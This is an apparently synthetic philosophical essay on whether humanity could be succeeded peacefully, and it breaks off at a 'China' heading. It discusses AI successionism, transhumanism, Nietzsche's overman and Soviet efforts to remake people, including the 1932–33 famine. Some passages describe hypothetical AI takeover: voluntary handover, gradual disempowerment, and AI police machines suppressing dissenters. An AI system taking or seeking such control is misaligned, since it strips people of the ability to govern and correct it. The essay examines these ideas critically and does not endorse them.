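# Could Humanity Be Succeeded Peacefully? Nietzsche's Surpassing of Man and the Forced Transformations of the Twentieth Century

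## What would a peaceful successor to humanity be?

A successor to humanity would be a being, or a kind of being, more capable than present humans that takes their place or their leading role. It might descend from people who had altered their own bodies and minds, or it might be a machine built by engineers. The succession would be peaceful if it happened without killing or the threat of force. By this definition, a peaceful succession could go ahead even if most people alive objected, and it could end with no humans left.

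People who doubt that this is possible point to the twentieth century, when several governments tried to produce a better kind of person. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties and the fascist movements of Europe promised to create a New Man. Nazi Germany also pursued eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by controlling or influencing who has children, as did the United States and Sweden through sterilisation laws. The communist and Nazi governments killed millions of people. On a pessimistic reading, the ambition itself led to the killing, because most people would rather stay as they are and anyone who means to remake them will eventually need force. On another reading, the ambition turned deadly because dictatorships took it up, and people who change themselves by choice have little in common with those regimes. Historians of utopian politics disagree about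 which reading fits the record.

Some critics, including the philosopher Émile P. Torres, see a line running from the old eugenics to the present. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) contrasts eugenicists who wanted certain groups within the species to dominate the rest with the investor Peter Thiel, who apparently wants a new species altogether. The comparison concerns their aims and says little about their methods. In the interview that Torres quotes, Thiel wants people "to be able to change" heart, mind and body, which implies that they would be permitted to change, whereas sterilisation laws used compulsion.

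Thiel's hope is a form of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives the examples of indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* compares the descendants transhumanists hope for to Nietzsche's overman, for whose sake he says man must be surpassed. Successionism, by contrast, holds that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes a gathering of successionists in New York in September 2025. Staff of the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did people from think tanks that shape American policy. Attendance is weak evidence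 of belief, since Samuel also met transhumanists there and one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. The humanist writer Sarah Bakewell objects more broadly, in *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism*, that both movements treat present humanity as "something transitional or wrong". Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, proposes that successionism spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves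 the pain. That might explain the view's appeal, but it would not show that the view is false.

### Descendants and machines

An altered human descendant comes from people through a series of changes, such as gene edits, drugs or brain implants. Everyone in the series is the child or later self of someone at the previous step. If the changes go far enough, the result is a posthuman, a being descended from or modelled on humans, with abilities far beyond theirs. An artificial mind that engineers build from scratch has no such ancestry, and the people around it can remain unaltered.

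Mind uploading, the still hypothetical transfer of a person's mind into software, could count as either altering humans or replacing them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has signed up with a startup that proposes to preserve his brain for this purpose. Someone who uploads expects to wake up as the program, which would make the program an altered human. Torres denies this because software can be copied. If one copy ran in France and another in China, the same self would be in two places at once. Torres thinks this makes no sense and concludes that the self was never transferred. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If they are right, an upload is an artificial mind with a dead person's memories, and a mass uploading would be a mass death even if everyone had chosen it. But the copying argument shows at most that two copies cannot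 both be the original. A defender could reply that what people want from survival is for their memories and character to continue, which a copy might make possible.

Torres (2026) also argues, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, that the word “successionism” hides a wish for successors who are transformed humans. Reporters apply it to people who want autonomous machines to displace humanity, so readers conclude that nobody else in Silicon Valley wants *Homo sapiens* to be replaced. But many people there reject replacement by autonomous machines and hope for posthumans who would be extensions of themselves. Torres describes a programme in two steps: create or become a new species, then let it replace the old one. Someone could accept the first step and refuse the second, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence could not last, because the old species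 would be useless to the new one and would use up resources.

The complaint about the word is fair, because a term that covers only machines leaves out altered humans. Torres's further charge, that hoping for posthumans amounts to favouring extinction, is harder to sustain. It depends on the prediction that coexistence must fail, and someone who does not share that prediction can hope for posthumans without wanting humanity to die out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of Torres's own examples, has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and added that they carry risks. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

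### What could happen to the humans

Humans could live beside a successor and keep running their own affairs, survive but lose control to it, or cease to exist. People often confuse these outcomes in public debate. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, records that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace the species. The post is compatible with that reading, but also with a future in which the machines leave for the stars and people stay at home in good health.

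People can lose a great deal of control without noticing, so the term needs a definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control comes in levels, and one group may have it where another does not. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if machines disrupt the things people depend on. A town might run its schools and water supply as its people like but have no say in whether machines cover the surrounding desert with solar panels, or in any other decision of that size. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work the paper discusses, distinguishes domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want, and from disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key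 role in settling humanity's future. The town has suffered disenfranchisement and perhaps nothing worse. Whether its people are living beside the successor or have lost control to it depends on which level of control one cares about.

Humanity could be succeeded peacefully through a handover, a deliberate transfer of control over its future to AI, or through gradual disempowerment, a loss of influence through many small shifts with no attack. People already openly disagree about handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) rejects Amodei's denial that he supports handover.

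Even whether humanity has ceased to exist depends on what "human" means, and some philosophers use the word broadly. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including ones that are not biological. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that a superintelligence could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* and, on Bostrom's definition, humanity would not have gone extinct. Two people may therefore agree that humanity must survive and want opposite things. It is safer to use "humans" to mean *Homo sapiens*. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* distinguishes terminal extinction, the complete and permanent disappearance of the species, from final extinction, the same disappearance with no successors left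 behind. A succession that ends with no humans is terminal extinction without final extinction.

### Control and experience

Humanity now fills two roles that a successor might take over separately. The first is judging and deciding what should happen, which a successor in control would take over. The second is having experiences. Many moral views hold that a world matters only because somebody in it feels something good or bad, and a successor in experience would be the one whose joys and pains counted.

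An unfeeling administrative system that governed eight billion contented people would have succeeded them only in control. If a human government ruled vast numbers of conscious programs, humans would still have control, but most of the experience in its territory would have moved into software. If machines with no inner life outlasted humanity, they would have control, and nothing apart from animals would have experiences.

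Arguments for succession in one role often fail to carry over to the other. Someone who believes that AI systems would govern more honestly than ministers has a reason to give them some control, perhaps with people still checking the largest decisions, but no reason to want fewer people. In Faggella's argument, as Vox reports it, consciousness is a flame, humanity is the torch now carrying it, and a better carrier might take it further. This requires machines to be conscious, which nobody has established. At the same event, a researcher from an AI company reassured Samuel on different grounds, saying that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they had been trained on human text. That argument is about inheriting a culture, and it would apply equally to machines that felt nothing.

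### Four tests

How a succession comes about is a separate matter from how it ends. Four tests apply to the way it happens.

1. No killing. Nobody dies by the act of another, whether the act is an attack or the knowing removal of food, water or heat. (Much of the dying under Stalin and Mao came from hunger.)
2. No coercion. Nobody uses force or threatens it, prison included, to make people accept the change.
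3. Consent. The people whom the change affects have agreed to it, understanding what it involves and with a real alternative open to them.
4. Room to refuse. Those who say no can go on living as they wish.

A succession is peaceful if it involves no killing or coercion. Consent and room to refuse are requirements beyond peace. In some ordinary situations, coercion is hard to distinguish from a lack of consent. If a clerk gets a brain implant because no employer will hire clerks without one, no one has used force on her, but whether she consented depends on how bad an alternative can be and still count as a real one.

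None of the tests deals with the state of the world after the succession. Torres, in the paper on superintelligence, similarly distinguishes Going Extinct, a process, from Being Extinct, a condition. David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humans died out, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people choose not to have children, but not a "killing-extinction". Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though it would involve no violence. Someone who shares Sidgwick's view could agree that a succession passed all four tests and still condemn it.

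Three invented cases show how the tests come apart.

In the war, a nation of enhanced people attacks its unenhanced neighbours and kills forty million of them. After winning, it takes the territory it wanted, withdraws behind the new border and never troubles the survivors again. The survivors have enough land and live much as they did before.

In the scenario of slowly falling births, each generation has fewer children than the last for three hundred years. No law discourages people from having children, but machines have become better company than most families, and raising a child takes time that people would rather spend on other things. The last human dies in bed at 104, and the machines carry on.

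Eighty per cent of the world's adults vote to give an AI government permanent control over all large decisions. Everybody keeps a home and an income. The twenty per cent who voted no live under the same government, and when one of their towns tries to elect a council with real powers, police machines close the polling station without injuring anyone.

| | No killing | No coercion | Consent | Room to refuse |
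|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes, for the survivors |
| Fall in births | Passes | Passes | Disputable | Passes only in part |
| Vote | Passes | Fails | Majority only | Fails |

The war is the only case that involves killing, and it leaves humans living beside their successor, in charge of their own affairs. The fall in births is peaceful and leaves no humans. Consent is disputable in that case because every couple agreed to their own childlessness, but nobody was asked about the end of the species or agreed to it. Room to refuse is partial for a related reason. A couple who want five children may have them, but they cannot have the full school and crowded street that used to come with a family of that size.

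The vote is peaceful only until the dissenters act. If the town had never tried to hold its election, an observer would have seen no force, even though the law was backed by the threat of it from the first day. If the AI government instead gives those who voted no a large island to rule themselves, nobody needs to close a polling station, and the dissenters can refuse its rule. They still have not consented to what happens in the rest of the world, and their grandchildren will grow up under a settlement they never voted on and that a stronger power could revise.

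## What did Nietzsche mean by surpassing man?

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a German philosopher who thought that Christianity, and the democratic movement that grew out of it, were making Europeans tame and mediocre. He hoped for a higher kind of human being, which in the 1880s he began to call the *Übermensch* (translated as overman, overhuman or superman). He never described the overman in much detail. Readers still disagree about whether he meant a new species, a rare sort of person, or something that individuals do to themselves, and about whether other people would have to suffer for it.

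### The rope and the buffoon

In *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, a philosophical story Nietzsche published in parts between 1883 and 1885, a hermit named Zarathustra comes down from his mountain after ten years alone. In the nearest town, he preaches to a crowd waiting in the market-place for a tightrope walker. "Man is something that is to be surpassed," he tells them, and asks what they have done about it. He says that every kind of being so far has created something beyond itself, and that man will be a laughing-stock to the overman, as the ape is to man.

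The crowd thinks he is announcing the tightrope show, so Zarathustra borrows the image. He compares man to a rope across an abyss, running from the animal to the overman, and says man is great because he is "a bridge and not a goal". In eighteen short paragraphs, each beginning "I love", he then praises people who use themselves up for what is to come. One of them is willing "to live on, or live no more" for the sake of his virtue. These people accept their own ruin, and nobody in the speech sacrifices anyone else.

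Zarathustra also warns the crowd about the "last man", who is healthy, comfortable and equal to everyone else, and no longer wants anything difficult. The crowd shouts that it would like to be the last man and that Zarathustra can keep his overman. Zarathustra has in effect asked the public for its consent, and when it refuses, he does not try to compel it. He gives up on crowds and decides to look for companions who will come along "because they want to follow themselves".

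Meanwhile, a buffoon runs out along the rope, shouts at the walker for blocking the way of someone better, and jumps over him. The walker falls to his death. Nietzsche returns to the scene in the third part of the book, where Zarathustra says that there are many ways to surpass man, and that only a buffoon thinks man can be jumped over. This is hard to read as anything other than a rejection of the short cut in which the better being clears the slower one out of its way.

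### What Nietzsche said in 1888

In *The Anti-Christ*, written in 1888, Nietzsche appears to rule out the idea, suggested by the ape and the rope, that the overman will be a new species. In section 3 he asks which type of human being people ought to breed and to will, as more valuable and more worthy of life. He is not asking "what ought to succeed mankind in the sequence of species", since he thinks that sequence ends with the human being. He says the more valuable type has existed often enough already, but only "as a lucky accident". In section 4 he adds that such successes keep appearing in very different cultures, and that they are a sort of overman compared with mankind as a whole. Even an entire tribe or nation can be such a success.

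In *Ecce Homo*, an intellectual autobiography from the same year, he complains that some readers think the overman is an idealised figure, half saint and half genius. Other "scholarly cattle" (in the translation quoted in Knoll's *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*) have suspected Nietzsche of Darwinism. He tells the first group to look for the overman in a Cesare Borgia sooner than in a Parsifal. Parsifal is the innocent knight of Wagner's last opera, and Borgia was a Renaissance commander who had rebellious captains of his own strangled. Nietzsche therefore denied both that the overman was a new species and that the overman would be gentle.

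These late passages are strong evidence because Nietzsche speaks in them as himself, whereas Zarathustra is a character in a story. But they may only show what he thought in 1888. In the second part of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra says that there has never yet been an overman, and that even the greatest man he has seen was all too human. This seems to conflict with the later claim that the type has already existed often enough. Either Nietzsche changed his mind, or he used the word in a strict sense in the story and a looser one afterwards.

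### Three readings

Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of transhumanism, and the dispute has made them spell out their readings of him. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quoted the market-place speech but rejected Nietzsche as an ancestor, granting only "some surface-level similarities". Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, answered that the similarities are fundamental. Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, defended Bostrom, while More (2010), in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, supported Sorgner. Knoll later agreed with Sorgner that Nietzsche was a forerunner, but disagreed about what the overman is.

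| | What the overman is | Was Nietzsche a forerunner of transhumanism? | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | An exceptional person who has grown and refined himself | Only superficially | Prologue to *Zarathustra* |
| Sorgner | A new species | Yes | *Zarathustra* and the notebooks |
| Hauskeller | A lone exceptional human who accepts reality as it is | No | Mostly *Ecce Homo*, with *The Anti-Christ* and *Zarathustra* |
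| More | An ideal for people who overcome themselves | Yes, and a direct influence | *Zarathustra* and *The Gay Science* |
| Knoll | A rare higher type of human | Yes, an aristocratic one | *The Anti-Christ*, *Ecce Homo* and an essay of 1874 |

There is good support in *Zarathustra* for reading the surpassing of man as something individuals do to themselves. In the market-place, Zarathustra preaches contempt for one's own happiness, reason and virtue. Later in the first part, he tells the creative person that the "worst enemy" he can meet will always be himself, and that he must be ready to burn in his own flame. In the second part, life tells Zarathustra that it must always overcome itself. In the 1990 essay that gave transhumanism its present name, More quoted the market-place challenge, so he can vouch for Nietzsche's influence at first hand. He took from Nietzsche the idea of people transforming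 themselves, and he argues that this need not "imply any kind of illiberal social or political system". He thinks a Nietzschean transhumanist might well help others to rise, from an overflow of strength rather than a sense of duty.

More admits that he is choosing what he likes from Nietzsche. He leaves out eternal recurrence, the idea that everything will happen again, identically and without end, although Nietzsche thought it inseparable from the overman. Hauskeller makes this idea central. On his account, the overman is strong enough to accept the world with all its suffering and to welcome living through it again unchanged. Someone like that has no reason to want an improved humanity, and Hauskeller cites Nietzsche's remark in *Ecce Homo* that improving humanity is the last thing he would promise. Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, replied that a person can say yes to a moment without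 being satisfied, and that overmen would keep setting themselves new goals. The reply is fair, but it does not explain why someone who could welcome the world exactly as it is would also need to replace the people in it.

Knoll holds that the overman is a rare higher type within the species. Sections 3 and 4 of *The Anti-Christ* come close to stating this outright, and Knoll shows that Nietzsche had held something similar since his youth. In the 1874 essay *Schopenhauer as Educator*, Nietzsche notes that when a species is about to pass into a higher one, its few scattered exceptional members matter, not the mass. He applies this to society and concludes that mankind should work at producing "individual great men", but he does not ask it to become another species. Knoll explains the rope by pointing out that Zarathustra is talking to people who have come to see a tightrope walker, so he picks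 an image they will follow. If Knoll is right, the overman is no successor to humanity in any ordinary sense, just as Goethe, one of Nietzsche's models of a great human being, did not replace other Germans.

Sorgner argues that the overman is a new species, asking how else one could understand a creature that stands between the animals and the overman. He adds that Nietzsche never doubted that species evolve, and attacked Darwin only over what living things strive for, which Nietzsche thought was power and not survival. Sorgner uses the notebooks to reconstruct how the new species would arise. Education makes active people stronger, so the gap between them and passive people widens until the two groups stand at the outer limits of what a human can be. Once there are many higher humans, and other conditions that Nietzsche leaves vague are met, several couples give birth to members of a new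 species at about the same time.

This is odd biology, and Nietzsche never published it. The notebooks are also unreliable support, since in a note of 1888 headed "Anti-Darwin" he flatly denies that man is progressing as a species and writes that higher types appear but do not last. Knoll's reading is therefore by far the best supported for the Nietzsche of 1888. The question is open for *Zarathustra*, and Knoll himself concedes that Nietzsche may have toyed with the idea of a new species when he wrote it. Bohan, a historian of transhumanism, has concluded that the controversy over Nietzsche's place in the movement's past is mostly "much ado about nothing".

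The dispute matters less to whether succession could be peaceful than one might expect, because it concerns what the overman is, not how he is to come about. Sorgner's new species could arrive through schooling and births, without harming anyone. Knoll's higher type belongs to our own species, yet Nietzsche's most violent sentences appear in the late works where that type is clearest.

### Who would pay for the higher type

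In the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), section 12, Nietzsche claims that living things grow at the expense of lesser powers, and that an advance can be measured by how much had to be sacrificed to it. He adds that sacrificing mankind as a mass to the flourishing of a single stronger species of man *would be* an advance. The section is mainly about the history of punishment, and the sentence is conditional. A defender can say that Nietzsche is explaining what "advance" means in his theory, not proposing a policy. Still, nothing in the passage suggests that he found the sacrifice too great.

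Nietzsche comes closer to policy in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). In section 62 he complains that the great religions have kept the human type at a lower level by preserving too much of what ought to perish. In section 203 he looks to new philosophers who would teach people that their future depends on human will and would prepare large experiments in *Zucht und Züchtung* to end the rule of accident over history. *Zucht* is discipline. *Züchtung* can mean the cultivation of a person or the breeding of cattle, so translators have to choose. Knoll argues that Nietzsche expected higher humans to come mainly from education, breeding and leisure. He also reports that eugenics fascinated Nietzsche in the 1880s. The scientist Josef Paneth lent Nietzsche a book by Francis Galton, the founder of the field, and traces of Nietzsche's own "eugenic calculations" survive in Paneth's letters and Nietzsche's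 writings. It is therefore too charitable to interpret all his talk of breeding as education.

Two sentences from 1888 are worse. In section 2 of *The Anti-Christ*, Nietzsche writes that "the weak and ill-constituted shall perish", calls this the first principle of "our philanthropy", and adds that people must help them perish. In *Ecce Homo*, discussing his early book on Greek tragedy, he imagines a new party of life that will take on the greatest of all tasks. Knoll quotes his description of that task as "breeding humanity to higher levels", and the rest of Nietzsche's sentence includes in it the merciless destruction of everything degenerating and parasitic.

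Sympathetic readers take the destruction to be figurative. Nietzsche was attacking two thousand years of Christian values, he liked the vocabulary of war and dynamite, and in the same book he calls himself a decadent, so on a literal reading he would have been calling for his own destruction. The figurative reading fits the passage about the party of life fairly well, since a value or an institution can be parasitic, but it fits *The Anti-Christ* badly, because "the weak and ill-constituted" are people. If he meant that sentence literally, the programme it describes fails the first test of a peaceful succession, that nobody dies by the act of another.

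But Nietzsche also attacked those who set out to improve mankind. In *Twilight of the Idols*, also from 1888, he writes that calling the taming of an animal its improvement is almost a joke, as anyone who has visited a menagerie should know. He says the keepers weaken the beast with fear, pain and hunger until it is sick, and that priests did the same to the nobles of early medieval Europe. His example of improvement by breeding is the Law of Manu, an ancient Indian code that he reads as an attempt to breed four castes at once. The code also had to keep the outcastes down, so it limited them to foods such as onions and garlic, let them take water only from swamps and animals' footprints, and forbade them to wash. Nietzsche concludes that every means so far used to make mankind moral has been thoroughly immoral.

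Nietzsche saw, then, that a programme for producing better people tends to need victims, but it is less certain whether he minded. In the same chapter he calls the world of Manu healthier and more spacious than the Christian one, and in section 57 of *The Anti-Christ* he defends its caste order as natural. He criticizes the improvers largely for lying about their methods.

His hostility to the state is easier to interpret. In *The New Idol*, a chapter of *Zarathustra*, Zarathustra calls the state "the coldest of all cold monsters" and says it lies when it claims to be the people. He urges his listeners to get away from it, because the bridges to the overman begin only where the state ends. This is incompatible with using a ministry or a secret police to produce overmen.

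Even so, people can coerce one another without a state, and a party of life might do so. Nietzsche was also inconsistent about the state. In *The Greek State*, an essay of 1872 that he left unpublished, he wrote that the state's actual aim was the preparation of genius. There and in *Beyond Good and Evil*, he held that a higher culture requires slavery in some form. Sorgner, who admires Nietzsche, describes his political vision as a society of two classes, in which most people do the practical work so that a few can create. He admits that this vision is "not very appealing".

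Nietzsche wrote both peaceful and violent passages about surpassing man, and he gave no rule for choosing between them. Most people who refuse to sacrifice the many to the few do so because they think everyone's life counts equally. Nietzsche regarded that belief as a Christian error and called equal rights a poisonous doctrine. A person who tries to change only himself can follow Nietzsche without hurting anybody. To someone who wants to change others, Nietzsche offers many warnings about priests and states but hardly any about harming people.

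### What later movements took from him

Nietzsche collapsed in January 1889 and never recovered his sanity. His sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, the widow of an antisemitic agitator, gained control of his papers and founded an archive. In 1901 she published *The Will to Power*, a book he had planned and then abandoned, which she and her assistants put together from his notebooks. The first edition had 483 sections, and by 1906 they had expanded it to 1,067. She also tampered with his letters to make herself look like his closest confidante, and in old age she welcomed Hitler to the archive.

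Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche's editing cannot account for the harshest passages in her brother's *Beyond Good and Evil*, *Genealogy* and *The Anti-Christ*. Nietzsche published the first two himself and finished the third before his collapse. His admirers have often blamed her for his reputation as a proto-Nazi, and she did make a heap of his notes look like a finished system that suited the nationalists around her.

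Alfred Baeumler, the philosopher who did most to fit Nietzsche to National Socialism, relied heavily on Nietzsche's notes. In *Nietzsche, der Philosoph und Politiker* (1931), he treated the will to power as the core of the philosophy and set eternal recurrence aside as a private religious experience. Nietzsche had insulted the Germans for years, which Baeumler explained as anger at Bismarck's Christian and middle-class empire on behalf of an older, warlike Germanic spirit. In 1933 the Nazi government gave Baeumler a chair of political education in Berlin.

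Nietzsche's views fitted Nazism poorly. As Sorgner points out, he wanted a united Europe rather than a dominant Germany, cared more about cultural than military power, and loathed antisemites, although he wrote bitterly about ancient Judaism as the source of Christianity. Some Nazis noticed the mismatch, and the educationist Ernst Krieck is supposed to have joked that Nietzsche would have made an excellent Nazi apart from his opposition to socialism, nationalism and racial thinking. Sorgner's further claim that the Nazis did not treat Nietzsche "as one of their own" is too strong, because Hitler posed for a photograph beside Nietzsche's bust and attended the funeral of Nietzsche's sister in 1935. The regime honoured Nietzsche's name, but its racial policy drew far more on doctors and race theorists than on *Zarathustra*.

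His influence on the Bolsheviks is less well known. The historian Bernice Glatzer Rosenthal traces it in *New Myth, New World* (2002), from Russian writers of the 1890s to the culture of Stalin's time. Before the revolution, a group of Marxists that included the novelist Maxim Gorky, the critic Anatoly Lunacharsky and the theorist Alexander Bogdanov read Nietzsche enthusiastically and tried to combine his ideas with Marx's. They kept his idea of heroic self-creation but applied it to the collective instead of the individual. Lunacharsky later ran Soviet education and culture for twelve years, and Bogdanov's ideas shaped Proletkult, a mass movement for a new proletarian culture. Even Leon Trotsky, who had written a hostile article on Nietzsche in 1900, used the word "superman" when he described the future communist human being.

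Rosenthal's evidence is strong for these men, who read Nietzsche, wrote about him and later held positions of authority. It is weaker for the 1930s, where she has to argue from resemblance. Stalinist art is full of hard, tireless heroes who remake the world by will, and she traces them partly to Nietzschean ideas that circulated without his name. She may be right, but Russian radicals had admired iron self-discipline since the 1860s, before Nietzsche had published a book, and artists could have taken that ideal from them.

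The Soviet government was hostile to Nietzsche, including during the worst of Stalin's killing. In the early 1920s officials put his works on lists of books to be removed from public libraries, which appalled Gorky. After Hitler came to power, Soviet writers routinely described Nietzsche as a prophet of fascism, and his books stayed out of print in the Soviet Union until its last years.

Nietzsche influenced someone if that person encountered his ideas, directly or at second hand, and took something from them. He is responsible for what the person did only if he recommended the act, or could at least have foreseen it, and his writing made it more likely. It is very hard to show that his writing made the communists' or the Nazis' acts more likely. Their leaders had doctrines, grievances and police forces that they did not get from Nietzsche, and it is difficult to name a massacre that would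 not have happened if he had never written.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same pages. Steven Aschheim's history *The Nietzsche Legacy in Germany* (1992) finds anarchists, feminists and Zionists among Nietzsche's followers, as well as the nationalists. Max More built a philosophy of individual liberty on the same market-place speech. How these readers used the idea of the overman depended on their other beliefs and on how much power they had over other people.

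Nietzsche fares worse on the first condition. He would have despised Hitler's movement for its nationalism and antisemitism, and he could not have foreseen its death camps. Baeumler had to leave out a great deal of Nietzsche's writing to present him as a National Socialist. But Nietzsche himself wrote, in a book he meant to publish, that the weak should perish and that others should help them perish.

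## What happened when communist states tried to make a new kind of person?

Trotsky, who still led the Red Army, called the future communist a superman at the end of *Literature and Revolution* (1923). He expected people to bring breathing, digestion and reproduction under conscious control, and to transform their own species through selective breeding and physical and mental training. The result would be "a higher social biologic type" whose average member would equal Aristotle, Goethe or Marx.

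Trotsky describes no compulsion in the passage. He imagines rival parties forming around different systems of education, and he calls the process self-education. But he always writes of "man" remaking himself, so he never has to ask which people would remake the others. He had been more specific in *Terrorism and Communism* (1920), where he defended compulsory labour under military discipline.

Most Bolsheviks expected to change people by changing their circumstances rather than by selective breeding. The Soviet eugenics movement stayed small, and the party shut it down around 1930. *Bolshevik Engineering of the “New Man” in the Early Soviet Period* (Porshneva, 2019) traces the theory to Friedrich Engels, who observed that peasants had become quite different people once big industry drew them in, and thought communal production would likewise need and produce different people. On this view,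 a government that changes how people work and what they own will also change their characters, without having to win them over first.

Alexander Bogdanov, a prominent Bolshevik, held that workers had to develop a new culture before the revolution, because socialism would need people already fit to run it. Soboleva (2017) explains in *The Concept of the “New Soviet Man” and Its Short History* that Trotsky thought the new culture would come afterwards. Bogdanov's approach would have meant waiting until enough people had changed. Lenin's party instead took power in 1917, when about four in five people in Russia were peasants.

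By 1920 the party also had a theory of force. *In Praise of War Communism* (Cohen, 1971) describes a book that Nikolai Bukharin, then the party's leading theorist, wrote during the civil war. Bukharin argued that revolution always shatters an economy and that the workers' state must rebuild it by coercion. He held that exploitation was "unthinkable" in such a state, so when it conscripted workers, the masses were merely organising themselves. In the same chapter he called coercion, from shooting to compulsory labour, a way of making communist humanity out of the human material of the capitalist age. Lenin wrote beside it, "Now this chapter is superb!" Cohen points out that the Bolsheviks had adopted these measures to survive a war and supplied the principle later. Bukharin soon changed his mind and spent the 1920s arguing that peasants could grow into socialism through the market, and Stalin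 had him shot in 1938.

### Schools, camps and class enemies

The party's 1919 programme gave schools the task of raising a generation able to establish communism. Officials staged festivals and mock trials to teach the new morality, and moved families into shared flats so they would learn to live collectively. Researchers at the Central Institute of Labour studied whether rhythmic factory work could train a worker's muscles and nerves. More than a million workers had taken part by 1938.

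The government also watched people, censored them and locked them up. Porshneva notes that European states had used surveillance and camps as emergency measures in the First World War, and that the Bolsheviks made them permanent. In 1933 Stalin told a closed meeting that the party had to work on the peasant with persuasion, economic pressure and repression at the same time.

Prison labour had its own educational theory, called reforging. Ruder's *White Sea Canal* describes it as hard labour under the secret police, meant to turn criminals and political prisoners into model citizens. Prisoners dug the canal, the showpiece of reforging, between 1931 and 1933, and Maxim Gorky helped edit a book praising it. The Dmitriev Affair's *Deaths on the White Sea Canal, 1931-1933* gives the official count of prisoner deaths in the camp complex as 1,438 in the first year, 2,010 in the second and 8,870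 in the third. The third-year deaths amounted to more than a tenth of the workforce, in a year of famine and an approaching deadline. Some survivors were freed, while others went on to work on the next canal.

Reforged prisoners were supposed to return to society, but the party had no such plan for the kulaks, the peasants it classed as rich. In a December speech, Stalin (1929) announced a policy of "eliminating the kulaks as a class". Local officials had quotas to fill and often counted a poor man as a kulak if he objected to the collective farm. In 1930 and 1931, the police deported about 1.8 million people to settlements in the far north, the Urals, Siberia and Kazakhstan.

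This policy is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the New Man. If changed conditions change people, a kulak without land should stop being a kulak, and his children should never become kulaks. Communist governments often assumed instead that class was permanent and inherited. In China, officials gave each rural family a class label during the land reform of around 1950, and the grandchildren of landlords were still suffering for their family's label in the 1970s.

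### Collectivisation and the Soviet famine

Stalin wanted collective farms partly so that the state could get grain to feed the towns and pay for imported machinery. He also called them the "principal base for remoulding the peasant". In the same speech he quoted Lenin's view that changing the small farmer's mentality was "a work of generations", and added that tractors would speed it up.

Soviet officials had few tractors and did not give peasants generations to change. In the autumn of 1929 fewer than one peasant household in ten belonged to a collective farm, but by March 1930 more than half did. Stalin then blamed local officials for going too far and let people leave, and by the autumn membership had fallen to about a fifth of households. Peasants never got a vote on collectivisation, but these departures show fairly well that they would have voted against it. Officials then resumed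 the pressure, and by 1932 most households were back in collective farms.

Peasants had slaughtered much of their livestock rather than hand it over, and the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor. Officials kept collecting grain from villages that had none to spare. In January 1933 the government barred peasants in Ukraine and the Kuban, a largely Ukrainian region of southern Russia, from leaving to look for food. Famine had begun earlier in Kazakhstan, where officials had taken the herds and forced nomads to settle.

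*Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses* (Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues, 2020) estimates excess deaths in 1932–34 at 3.94 million in Ukraine and 3.32 million in Russia, excluding Kazakhstan. Earlier estimates for Ukraine ranged from 2.6 to 5 million. The Kyiv Post reported Levchuk's estimate of 8.7 million deaths across the whole Soviet Union, with Kazakhstan losing 22.4 per cent of its people, Ukraine 13.3 and Russia 3.2. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put the Soviet total at 5.5 to 6.5 million. By any of these totals, hunger killed several times as many people as were executed between 1921 and 1953, about 800,000 according to official records.

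Historians still disagree about why Ukraine suffered so much more than Russia. Davies and Wheatcroft stress bad harvests and bad farming policy, which affected the whole country. Levchuk and colleagues found that Kyiv and Kharkiv provinces lost about 200 and 191 people per thousand, against 108 and 102 in the main grain provinces of Odesa and Dnipropetrovsk. The grain provinces should have fared worst if grain collection alone explained the deaths. The researchers conclude that harsher repression accounts for the difference, and that nationality may have been a key reason for the repression. Their conclusion fits the travel ban better than the harvest explanation does. It also means that some of these deaths may have had more to do with Moscow's fear of Ukrainian nationalism than with any plan to remould peasants.

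### China

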